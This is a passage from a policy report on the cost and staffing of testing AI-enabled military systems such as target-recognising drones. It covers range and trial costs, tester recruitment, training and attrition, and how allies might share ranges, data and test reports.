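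| Clean trials | Small drone, cost | Small drone, range days | Large aircraft, cost | Large aircraft, range days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | $55,000 | 1 | $5.5 million | 6 |
| 299 | $747,500 | 8 | $74.8 million | 75 |
| 2,995 | $7.5 million | 75 | $749 million | 749 |

Testing every monthly update of the small drone to 99% would cost about 9 million dollars and take 96 range days a year. A large programme could afford the money, but a range open 200 days a year could serve only two such drones, so a force with ten of them would run short of ranges before money. For the large aircraft, 299 trials would not fit into a month, whatever the budget.

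Setting up varied scenes strains the range more than flying extra missions does. If results from the same scene had a correlation of 0.1, testers could fly three missions in each of 120 scenes, and the 360 flights would provide as much information as 300 independent ones. The 61 extra flights would cost about 150,000 dollars. But if range staff could set up only four new scenes a day, the trial would take 30 days, and the next update would arrive as the trial ended.

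Programmes with expensive trials may have to claim a lower reliability. At the same prices, 59 trials of the large aircraft would take 15 range days and cost 14.75 million dollars, and if there were no failures, they would support a claim of 95% reliability.

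## What it costs to hire, train and keep testers

A bad test plan can waste most of the flights in a trial. In the earlier example, 300 flights over ten scenes counted as only about 77 independent trials, and a team without a good statistician might not have noticed until the flying was over. Advocates of new testing capacity therefore want a permanent group of expert testers as well as ranges and agreed measures. The cost of that group depends on salaries, how long recruits take to become useful, and how long they then stay.

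### What an AI tester has to know

Suppose the vehicle-recognising drone misses several tanks at dusk while the jammers are on. A statistician can work out whether the misses are more than chance. A machine-learning specialist would check how many dusk pictures the developers used in training, and a software engineer would check whether the drone's processor dropped frames. Someone who knows the weapon might remember that the drone climbs when it loses radio contact, which makes every tank smaller in the picture. An experienced operator would know whether units fly at dusk at all. If the team lacks one of these people, it may have the developer fix the wrong fault.

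Testers also have to explain their results to the people who will rely on the weapon. The National Academies describe how testers on Project Maven, a Pentagon effort to analyse drone video with AI, translated technical scores into terms operators could use. For an operator planning a mission, knowing that half the objects a detector flags will be civilian is much more useful than knowing that its F1 score is 0.65.

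The Pentagon's official description of the job, DoD Cyber Exchange's *AI Test & Evaluation Specialist*, lists 67 core items of knowledge, skill and work, including hypothesis testing, coding, machine-learning theory, attacks on AI models and the way users interact with a system. It gives weapons much less attention. Safety standards and knowledge of the organisation's own missions appear only among eight additional items, and neither list mentions radar or jamming. The description has to fit AI testers across the whole department, so a weapons team would need to add its own weapons-specific requirements. Slides published by AFCEA (2026), an association for military communications and technology specialists, still listed the role in April.

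Few people know all five fields (statistics, machine learning, software, the weapon and military operations). If one tester in five were strong in any given field, and strength in one were unrelated to strength in the others, only about three in 10,000 would be strong in all five. The real number is probably higher, because many statisticians also know some machine learning.

Jon Elliott, who led testing at the Pentagon's AI office when it was new, said that the department had always been short of testers and that AI experts were in demand everywhere (Harper, *DOD faces workforce challenges for AI test and evaluation*). To address this, he said, the department could recruit AI specialists and teach them how the military tests, or teach its existing testers how neural networks reach their decisions. Testers who have measured a truck's reliability by driving it 5,000 miles around a track have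 to learn why that method does not work for a self-driving truck.

The National Academies expected the Air Force to get better results from training designed by people with long experience of AI testing than from relying mainly on retraining its current testers. They also suggested following the model of law schools, where everyone takes the same core courses and then specialises. That seems more realistic than looking for people who know everything. A team needs each kind of expert, and each expert needs to know enough about the others' work to see when to ask for help.

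### What the Pentagon teaches its testers

The best public account of the test workforce is the *Test and Evaluation Workforce Report* (August 2025) from the Office of the Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering. It puts the workforce at nearly 10,000 people, about 80% of them civilians. Engineers are the largest civilian group, followed by mathematicians and statisticians. This workforce is a good base for AI testing, which uses much of the same statistics, but the office does not say how many of its members know anything about machine learning.

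Testers have three years after taking a post to earn the first level of certification, or five if the post requires the second. The listed courses take 40 hours at the first level and another 133 at the second, a little over four working weeks in total. They cover how the Pentagon buys weapons and plans tests, and how systems engineering works. None of the course descriptions mentions AI. A drone that is updated monthly could go through 60 versions in the five years a tester has to finish both levels.

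The office plans to fill such gaps with specialist credentials, each combining several courses with a final project or assessment. Of the 17 credentials in July 2025, ten were in planning, one was in design, five were in development and one was in use. The one in use takes 32 hours and teaches statistical methods, including how to choose a sample size and design an experiment.

In 2023 the National Academies listed credentials in testing AI and testing autonomous systems among the first set planned. More than two years later neither was in use, so a manager choosing someone to test a targeting model had no official AI testing credential to look for. A motivated tester could still learn a good deal. Some courses for the unfinished credentials were already available, commercial online courses are free to staff, and certified testers have to complete 80 hours of further learning every two years.

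DOT&E reported in its fiscal 2025 review that measuring the performance and risk of AI-enabled systems requires expertise in software integration and data analytics. It had asked for more of that expertise a year earlier. It now plans to study which skills the department lacks after the recent cuts in test staff.

Nobody has published how many AI testers the Pentagon has or needs. Several speakers told the National Academies that the Air Force had no baseline of AI testing skills, and the Academies recommended a survey of the whole service. GAO found that the Pentagon had not finished defining and identifying its AI workforce. The Office of the Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering lists a thorough analysis of gaps in the test workforce as an idea for the future. Officials can show that there is a shortage, but without these figures they cannot work out what it would cost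 to end it.

Test organisations have to choose between training all their testers briefly and training a few in depth. A 40-hour AI course for 10,000 testers would take 400,000 hours of staff time, which would cost $50 million at $125 an hour. The course would help ordinary testers recognise a bad AI test, but it would not teach them to design a good one. The same 400,000 hours would give 400 people about six months of training each.

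### What the government pays

Recent federal advertisements show what the government offers people with AI and software skills. The National Security Agency's *AI Engineer* (2026), a copy of a February job posting, lists salaries of $87,362 to $197,200 for permanent posts from entry level to expert. US Tech Force, a programme that brings technologists into federal agencies for two years, expected to pay between $150,000 and $200,000, according to Fortune (2025). The Pentagon's part of that programme, called War Force, advertised for software engineers at salaries starting at $125,776 (Terrill, 2026: *Pentagon launches ‘War Force’ campaign in push for software engineers*). Its recruits are to work on the department's AI strategy and other large projects, not specifically on testing.

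These salaries are good by most standards, but they stop at about $200,000. Leading AI companies pay experienced engineers well above that, often partly in shares. The comparison is rough because a company's best-paid researchers do different work from military testers. The Office of the Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering has not yet examined how differences between private and government opportunities affect testers, and lists that too as a possible future project.

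The department can pay more to exceptional candidates for critical technical posts. It also has a fund that testers share with people in other hard-to-fill civilian jobs. The fund has typically provided about $10 million for recruitment, retention and relocation, and another $10 million for repaying student loans. If a company offered $300,000 to an AI tester earning $180,000, matching the offer would cost the department an extra $120,000 a year. At that rate, keeping 83 testers for a year would use up the $10 million for recruitment, retention and relocation.

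People are drawn to this work for reasons besides money. Few companies can offer an engineer the chance to test a fighter's software against a crewed jet, and some people join because they want to protect troops. Slow hiring and fear of dismissal discourage people, and higher salaries would not fix either problem.

### How many people leave

The workforce report gives no attrition rate for testers, although the office that wrote it tracks their gains and losses. The Defense Department's whole civilian workforce fell by nearly 11%, from 778,188 in December 2024 to 695,248 in January 2026, according to GAO counts cited by Terrill. The department lost 24,366 technical employees by the end of fiscal 2025 and another 2,787 in the following three months.

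None of this gives a normal attrition rate for testers. The technical category is broad, and a rate can't be calculated from the losses without the number of technical staff at the start. The year was also unusual because Hegseth froze hiring in February 2025, so managers needed his approval to fill an empty civilian post. NavyCRF's *Pentagon failed to assess impact of cuts to civilian workforce, watchdog finds* reports that GAO concluded the department had not evaluated how the reductions affected readiness or workload.

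The military's cyber workforce may be the closest comparison, because it also competes with technology companies for staff. Pentagon slides presented at an AFCEA event put the civilian vacancy rate at 16.2%, down from fiscal 2023, and the average hiring time at under 80 days. At that vacancy rate, a team with 30 posts would have about five empty. These figures suggest that the Pentagon can improve recruitment when it makes a field a priority, but they don't show how often experienced people leave.

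### A team of 30

An example with invented figures shows why departures matter so much. A test team has 30 posts, each of which costs $250,000 a year in salary, benefits and overheads. Every recruit starts as a novice and becomes proficient after three years. A share a of the team leaves each year, regardless of experience, and the team replaces them immediately. In the long run, the share of the team with at least three years' experience is (1 − a)³, so

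proficient testers = 30 × (1 − a)³

cost of each = $7.5 million ÷ proficient testers

The table also shows what happens if training takes only two years.

| Staff leaving each year | Proficient, three years' training | Cost of each | Proficient, two years' training | Cost of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 26 | $292,000 | 27 | $277,000 |
| 10% | 22 | $343,000 | 24 | $309,000 |
| 15% | 18 | $407,000 | 22 | $346,000 |
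| 20% | 15 | $488,000 | 19 | $391,000 |
| 25% | 13 | $593,000 | 17 | $444,000 |

If 10% leave each year, the force pays $7.5 million for 30 people and has about 22 who can run a test on their own. If 25% leave, it pays the same amount and has about 13. Officials who track only spending and filled posts would miss the difference.

The three-year training time is an assumption, but it seems reasonable because the National Security Agency puts some of its new AI engineers through a three-year programme of courses and postings to different offices. A recruit who already knows machine learning might need only a year to learn how the military tests, while one who knows neither machine learning nor testing might need more than three.

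The example understates the team's capacity by counting novices as useless, since a second-year recruit can label pictures or check trackers. But it also ignores the time it takes to teach them, which overstates capacity. If each novice takes up a quarter of a proficient tester's time, then with 10% leaving, eight novices take up the time of two testers, leaving the equivalent of 20 proficient testers. With 25% leaving, 17 novices take up the time of more than four of the 13 proficient testers, leaving the equivalent of about eight.

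Companies are also more likely to hire away proficient testers than beginners. If 10% of novices and 25% of proficient testers leave each year, the team settles at about 16 proficient testers, costing $482,000 each. A retention bonus that starts in the fourth year would therefore make more sense than a large signing bonus.

Higher pay could reduce the cost of each proficient tester if it persuaded people to stay. Suppose a raise of $40,000 per post cut departures from 25% to 10%. The team would cost $8.7 million instead of $7.5 million, but each proficient tester would cost $398,000 instead of $593,000. With the same drop in departures, the raise could be as high as $182,000 per post before the cost of each proficient tester returned to $593,000. Nobody has shown that a raise would have this effect on military testers. The department could find out at fairly low cost by offering one at a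 few test centres and comparing departures with those at similar centres.

### Permanent staff

Permanent government testers are best placed to make the final judgement on a weapon, because they do not work for a company that sells weapons and can remember why a trial three years ago went wrong. But their independence depends on their position in the organisation, because a tester may hesitate to fail a programme if its manager controls their promotion.

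The main problem is time. In 2023 the National Academies judged that the Air Force could not build an AI testing workforce fast enough to meet its needs over the following five years. They recommended moving people who already had the skills into testing and asking for volunteers among existing testers. They also wanted the service to record AI testing skills in personnel files and track them throughout a career, so that it would not spend three years training an officer and then post them to an unrelated job. A test team loses as much expertise when an officer is routinely reassigned as when one resigns.

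### Research institutes and universities

The Pentagon's testing office long relied on the non-profit Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), which can keep specialists in one field for years and does not sell weapons. William LaPlante, the former chief weapons buyer, called the expert contractors from IDA, MITRE (another non-profit) and similar organisations highly valuable, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. But an institute depends on its customers for money, so it could be reluctant to criticise them. That matters less when the customer is an independent testing office than when it is the programme buying the weapon.

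The end of contractor support in 2025 showed how quickly a customer can lose this expertise. CBS News reported that IDA's president, Norton Schwartz, told staff that the office had terminated all of IDA's tasks and that the institute could not sustain its staffing levels. IDA had decided to shrink its workforce but had not dismissed anyone at that point. An office can sign a new contract in months, but if the analysts have found other jobs by then, their replacements may need years to learn the work.

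GAO suggested that the department consider having its own store of test data. The department probably needs one no matter who does the analysis, because IDA also managed the office's test data, and a new analyst can repeat an old calculation only if the data are available.

Universities are better suited to developing methods and teaching than to running a trial every month. Many students and academics lack security clearances, and researchers want to publish their results. The National Academies recommended that university-affiliated and federally funded research centres run the Air Force's training in AI testing, because few parts of the service had the expertise. They also suggested scholarships for students who agree to work for the service after graduating. If a two-year scholarship cost $60,000 a year and the graduate then served for four years, it would add $30,000 to the cost of each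 year's work. When a university contract ends, the trained graduates remain, and so do the course materials if the department has the right to keep using them.

### Commercial contractors

Companies can supply specialists quickly and for short periods. If a contractor charged $400,000 a year for each proficient tester, ten extra people for a two-month exercise would cost the force about $667,000, compared with $2.5 million a year for ten permanent posts. At that rate, the contractor would be cheaper than the team of 30 for year-round work only if more than about 14.5% of the team left each year. The department therefore has a good reason to use contractors for peaks in the workload, but a weaker one for routine retesting.

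Independence is harder to secure because the contractor may also build AI for the military, or hope to work for the company whose drone it is testing. The department can require the contractor to disclose its other customers and bar it from testing their products, but this leaves fewer experts to choose from, since many of the companies that know most about military AI also sell it. A company with a conflict of interest could still build test software if government testers chose the test pictures and checked the scores.

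A contractor may leave the department with little more than a report that the drone recognised 94% of vehicles. To repeat the test after the next update, the department also needs the pictures, the labels, the scoring software with its settings, and the raw results. The original contract can require all of these, usually for much less than the contractor would charge once it knew the department had no alternative.

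### Secondments

In a secondment, a company lends an employee to the government, or the government lends one to a company. The Pentagon's Public-Private Talent Experience programme allows both. For US Tech Force, some companies will nominate experienced engineering managers to take two years' leave. The Institute for Law & AI's *US Tech Force* notes that the programme is unusually large. Tech Force aims to hire more than 1,000 people across the government, whereas an earlier AI recruitment drive hired about 250 between October 2023 and October 2024.

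If a recruit arrives with AI skills but needs a year to learn military testing, a two-year term provides only one proficient year. If the recruit costs $250,000 a year, the force pays $500,000 for the proficient year. Someone who stayed for six years would provide five proficient years at $300,000 each. But the short term is part of what the government offers recruits. Scott Kupor, the federal personnel chief, told potential recruits that technology leaders would be clamouring to hire them afterwards, according to MeriTalk's *OPM launches US Tech Force to recruit early career talent*.

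The programme's partners include Anduril, which makes military drones. An engineer on leave from such a company should not score its drones or a rival's, because the results could affect the employer to which the engineer will return. The engineer could still teach government testers how developers tune a model to do well on a known test, or write software that the testers will keep using. Sending testers to companies would avoid some of these conflicts, and the testers would bring the knowledge back to the government unless the company persuaded them to stay.

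### Automated tools

Testing software can rerun an AI system on thousands of stored pictures overnight and compare the results with last month's. It costs little to run once built, and it tests every supplier's system the same way. But testers have to know it exists, and DOT&E wrote in its fiscal 2024 review that the department needed to do more to teach test agencies and programmes which AI testing tools were available and how to use them.

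Tools help experts more than they replace them. If software saved every proficient tester 30% of the working week, the 13 on the team with high turnover could do the work of 18, still fewer than the 22 on the stable team. Someone also has to notice when the stored pictures no longer resemble the battlefield. If that person leaves, the software will still produce scores every night, and they may look normal even when the pictures are out of date.

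### What the force should keep for itself

Government staff should decide what a test must cover and whether the weapon has passed, because those are the decisions a supplier would most like to influence. The government should also own the test data and the means of repeating each test. It can hire institutes, companies or universities for the rest, depending on price and the work involved, and will probably need several of them until it has trained enough people of its own.

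A force can find out how much it depends on particular people before they leave. Once a year, it could give a second team the stored files from an old trial and ask them to reproduce the result. If the first team reported 94% and the second gets 89%, the first may have relied on something nobody wrote down, such as a habit of discarding blurred pictures. The force can then ask the first team what they did differently.

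## Whether countries can share ranges and measures

Few armed forces could pay for all this testing alone. Britain awarded the company QinetiQ a five-year contract worth £1.5 billion, or about £300 million a year, to run and modernise 16 ranges and test facilities, according to Defence Equipment and Support's *£1.5 billion contract with QinetiQ for test and evaluation services*. A country without ranges would also have to find land and buy instruments.

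Sharing a range would spread its fixed costs. In the earlier example, a range that cost 20 million dollars a year had to charge 400,000 dollars a day if users booked only 50 days. If four countries each booked 50 days, the daily charge would fall to 100,000 dollars. Allies could also combine their trial results. An army that flies 100 missions without a failure can claim about 97% reliability at 95% confidence, while three armies that each fly 100 failure-free missions with the same drone can jointly claim 99%. The usual conditions for such a claim still apply, and all three armies would have to use the same software version and definition of failure.

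### Britain's rules for its own and its allies' AI

The UK Ministry of Defence's main policy on military AI is JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024). It requires teams to define a system's operating conditions, set performance targets and show that the system meets them, with greater confidence where failure would be more dangerous. Teams must also keep verification data separate from training data and, after an update, test old behaviour as well as new. The ministry lets each programme set its own targets. Where AI replaces a person or an older system, a team may be able to argue that the risk is no greater than before.

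British rules are stricter for AI that Britain receives than for AI it shares. Before British forces use another country's model, a senior officer responsible for AI "must" be satisfied that it meets British policy. When Britain shares its own model, the officer "should" check, as far as possible, that the ally's use would follow that policy. Britain therefore makes the final decision about what its forces use, but it does not require its testers to repeat all of an ally's tests.

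Each part of the UK Ministry of Defence reports to a top official every year, and the ministry publishes a summary. In the first summary, *Laying the Groundwork* (2025), the ministry described its progress as "at a formative stage" and said the biggest challenge was finding enough qualified people. The summary draws on organisations' own reports, so the true position may be worse. CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* adds that contracts do not yet include the duty to monitor models in service.

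Britain has also started comparing products directly. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Launching the AI Model Arena* describes a platform for testing up to 100 suppliers' models on performance, reliability, robustness and security. In September 2026 the ministry opened a competition on the platform for models that detect military objects from swarming drones. Stotles, a tender-tracking service, lists the competition's value as £2.5 million. The ministry's *DDAITF/008 Computer Vision Capability* scheduled two stages of testing to finish by 30 October and a third for early 2027. Suppliers receive feedback on how their models performed.

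Foreign governments can already pay to use some British ranges, according to STFC's *MOD/QinetiQ LTPA Ranges and Facilities*. Britain is planning new test services that could combine simulation, centrally funded live ranges and portable equipment, but Defence Equipment and Support's *Defence Test and Evaluation Service Future (DTES)(F)* (2026) gives a start date of April 2033.

### NATO's test centres

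NATO's accelerator, DIANA, helps companies develop technology with both civilian and military uses and gives them access to a network of test centres. The network grew from 90 centres to 182 in March 2024, according to NATO, and DIANA says it now has more than 200. For 2026, DIANA chose 150 companies, its largest group so far, with autonomy among the ten themes. Companies receive funding and can apply for more to cover the centres' fees, according to NATO DIANA's *Test Centres*.

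Most of these centres could not replace a weapons range. NATO says the centres are based in existing universities and research centres, and its *DIANA Network* lists Belgian institutes for microelectronics, fluid dynamics and inflammation research. A microelectronics laboratory could test whether the vehicle-recognising drone's processor overheats, but testers could not fly the drone there at tanks covered in netting while jamming its radio. An army that wants to buy the drone would still need to see the company's results and decide whether they covered its own operating conditions.

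### Trials by Australia, Britain and the United States

Australia, Britain and the United States test AI together under their defence pact, AUKUS. At their first AI trial, in England in April 2023, a joint swarm detected and tracked military targets. Engineers retrained models while the drones were in the air, and the three countries exchanged models, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *AUKUS Partners Demonstrate Advanced Capabilities Trial*. In October 2024 operators in Australia and the United States remotely controlled each other's systems, the Australian Department of Defence reports. In July 2025 the partners used AI on air, land and sea systems to oppose a mock amphibious landing, and later that year they tested about 30 systems on Australia's east coast.

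In March 2026 soldiers from the three AUKUS countries spent three weeks on Salisbury Plain, in near-continuous rain, searching woodland with swarms of up to six drones, compared with two in earlier exercises. The Australian Department of Defence's *AUKUS partners test drone swarm tactics* (2026) says the models got better at spotting targets as operators confirmed what the drones had found. A shared command centre passed mission data between the partners almost immediately.

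These trials are good evidence that allies can fly drones together and exchange software. The department gives no recall or false-alarm rate for Salisbury Plain, so the trials are weak public evidence of reliability. It also does not give the cost or say how the partners divided it.

Hing-Wah Kwok, an Australian defence scientist, praised the partners' ability to retrain models in the field and swap them rapidly through common standards. That speed makes testing harder. If each country retrained a shared model once a week, each army would receive two foreign versions a week. It would need almost 600 missions in total, without a failure, to show at 95% confidence that each version was 99% reliable.

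The partners also planned to develop a "baseline" for using autonomous equipment during 2026, according to the Royal Navy's *AUKUS nations to build on last year's successes* (2026). This baseline could lead to common measures, but since it concerns the use of equipment, it may cover only procedures.

### India, Ukraine and China

India's framework for Evaluating Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ETAI) has five principles, including reliability and robustness, safety and security, and transparency, according to The Week's *Defence ops to get smarter* (2024). Central Chronicle's *AI is revolutionising modern warfare* reports that the Scientific Analysis Group developed it. India's most senior military officer launched it in October 2024, yet in a 2025 statement to the UN, the Government of India said it "is developing" such a framework, which suggests the work was unfinished. Testers can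 use principles like these to decide which subjects to cover, but a foreign buyer would also need to know how Indian testers measured each one.

In Ukraine, foreign companies can have a weapon tested against an enemy who is really trying to defeat it, which no range can offer. In July 2025 Brave1, the Ukrainian government's defence technology agency, invited companies to send weapons for Ukrainian forces to try at the front. The company supplies the weapon and online training, and the forces send back a report. Brave1 was particularly interested in air defence, including interceptor drones and AI guidance.

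The company gets the trial report, but its own country's army may see only what the company chooses to pass on. An army that wants to rely on the trial should ask, before the weapon leaves for Ukraine, to receive the full record, including failed launches. Even a full record from the front will often lack ground truth, and it describes performance under Ukrainian orders, against Russian jamming and in Ukrainian weather.

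China has built large test sites of its own. Satellite images published in 2021 showed full-size outlines of American warships and a ship-sized target on rails at a range in the Taklamakan desert. Work began in 2018 on a test area for uncrewed vessels near Zhuhai, on the south coast, covering more than 700 square kilometres of sea. Satellite images cannot show how often a Chinese model recognises its target.

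### A precedent from missile testing

The United States has looked abroad for land on which to test hypersonic weapons, which manoeuvre at more than five times the speed of sound. Albon (2025) reported in *How Trump's 'Golden Dome' could speed up hypersonic range expansion* that the Pentagon's Test Resource Management Center had cut a list of more than 1,600 possible sites worldwide to three, one each in Australia, Alaska and New Mexico. The Pentagon already had ranges over the sea, but flights over land are better for testing how decoys or faulty navigation affect a missile. All three sites needed long approvals and new money. At the normal pace, flights at the two American sites could start by 2029.

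In November 2024 the AUKUS countries agreed to use each other's facilities for hypersonic tests and share technical information. They planned up to six series of flights by 2028 with a joint fund of $252 million, according to U.S. Indo-Pacific Command. The first flight took place in July 2025. In a separate US programme, the Air Force had released at least one hypersonic cruise missile over an Australian range by October 2026, as The New Voice of Ukraine's *U.S. Air Force tests new Mach 7 hypersonic cruise missile in Australia* reports.

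The public in the host country may learn very little about the tests. In March 2026, Greene's *Woomera Range Complex* reported that both governments had declined to give details of joint missile tests in South Australia. David Shoebridge, a Greens senator, objected to the secrecy and said that weapons testing at Woomera for a foreign power harmed First Nations peoples. A government that offers land for testing autonomous weapons should expect similar objections, especially if it cannot explain how safety staff will contain the weapons.

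The missile programme shows that allies can share land and agree on funding in advance. But it involves a few expensive flights, whereas a drone with monthly updates may need hundreds of cheap ones each month. If shipping the drone and its crew to Australia took three weeks, the next update would arrive soon after testing began. Shared ranges therefore make most sense for large autonomous aircraft, which need more airspace than many countries have, and for occasional trials in an unfamiliar climate. Armies will need sites closer to home for routine retesting.

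### Secret pictures and suppliers' property

Allies can easily agree on a formula for recall, but they also need pictures to apply it to, and the most useful ones may be secret. Under British policy, a model developed with classified data must be at least as highly classified as the data. Developing a model with even a few hundred secret pictures of enemy rocket launchers could therefore stop Britain from sharing it. Test results can be just as sensitive, because an enemy that learned a drone misses 40% of vehicles under netting would know to buy netting.

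Countries could share test methods and keep their data at home. Each country would count errors in the same way but use its own pictures. The European Defence Agency has published a ten-step process for developing and checking military AI, with a review after each phase. The agency warns that developers usually train and test models on only a few curated datasets. Testing in several countries would help with that problem, but scores from different pictures are hard to compare. The countries could therefore also run every model on the same small set of unclassified pictures.

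A country could also run an ally's model on its own secret pictures and send back only the score. A platform like Britain's Model Arena might do this for allies. The ally could learn, without seeing the pictures, that its drone recognises only 62% of rocket launchers. But the testing country would also learn about the weakness, and would temporarily hold a copy of the model.

Suppliers may refuse to allow that copy, and an army may not have the right to share even its own test results if the supplier owns the flight logs. British policy advises officials to settle the ownership of data, models and tests in the contract, and to check whether foreign export controls restrict them. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems*, a 2022 report on civilian AI, discusses dividing a safety argument into parts and hiding the contents of the supplier's part. For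 the drone, the hidden part would be the model, which is where an ally most needs to look for faults. It would be simpler for the original buyer to insist, before awarding the contract, on the right to show test records to named allies.

### Different rules and the weakest pass mark

Allies also have different rules of engagement, the orders on when forces may fire. If a drone strikes a military fuel lorry driven by a civilian contractor, one army might count the strike as a success and another as a wrongful attack. The armies might also set different pass thresholds for the same model. A report that gives only the result "passed" would be of little use to either ally.

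They could avoid this by exchanging a record of every vehicle in the trial, including its true identity, the model's score for it and what the drone did. Each army could then apply its own rules and, at least for the model's labels, its own threshold. Unfortunately, this is the information governments and suppliers most want to keep to themselves.

A common pass mark could also be too lenient. Suppose three allies have drones that wrongly flag 2, 15 and 80 of every 10,000 civilian vehicles. If the allies decide by consensus and none will accept a limit that its own drone fails, the limit cannot be lower than 80. The maker of the best drone could then let its false alarms rise from 2 to 80 per 10,000 and still pass. The allies could avoid this by agreeing on measures but not on pass marks. A common minimum could still keep out the worst products, provided that members remained free to set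 stricter limits.

NATO was developing a certification standard for responsible AI when Britain published its policy in 2024. A certificate would save buyers more work if it included the measured rates and operating conditions, because buyers could then check them against their own limits.

### Accepting an ally's test report

Under mutual acceptance, a country would treat an ally's test results as part of its own evidence. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems*, a 2025 paper on American defence AI, groups evidence under explicit claims, which is a useful way to organise a report for allies. One claim might be that "this version finds at least 90% of tanks on open ground in daylight without jamming". An ally could accept that claim and use its own range days to test on snow. It would also have to consider differences in equipment, since the same model may perform worse with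 another camera or a slower processor.

If the ally has the recordings, it can check the report with little work by rescoring a random sample. If one result in ten is wrong, rescoring 29 recordings gives a 95% chance of finding at least one mistake. If one in 100 is wrong, the ally would need to rescore 299 for the same chance. Rescoring would catch careless scoring, but it wouldn't reveal whether the first country had left difficult conditions out of the trial.

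Someone still has to judge whether the evidence supports the claims. According to the 2022 report on civilian AI, different auditors should ideally reach the same verdict, but objective criteria are hard to find. The report also says auditors need a high level of expertise in both safety and data science. A small country therefore cannot rely on its allies for everything. Five experts of its own, at the earlier figure of 250,000 dollars a post, would cost 1.25 million dollars a year, compared with 7.5 million for the team of 30. The AUKUS partners could try the arrangement first, by sending a test record with every model they exchange and having the receiving country rescore a sample.
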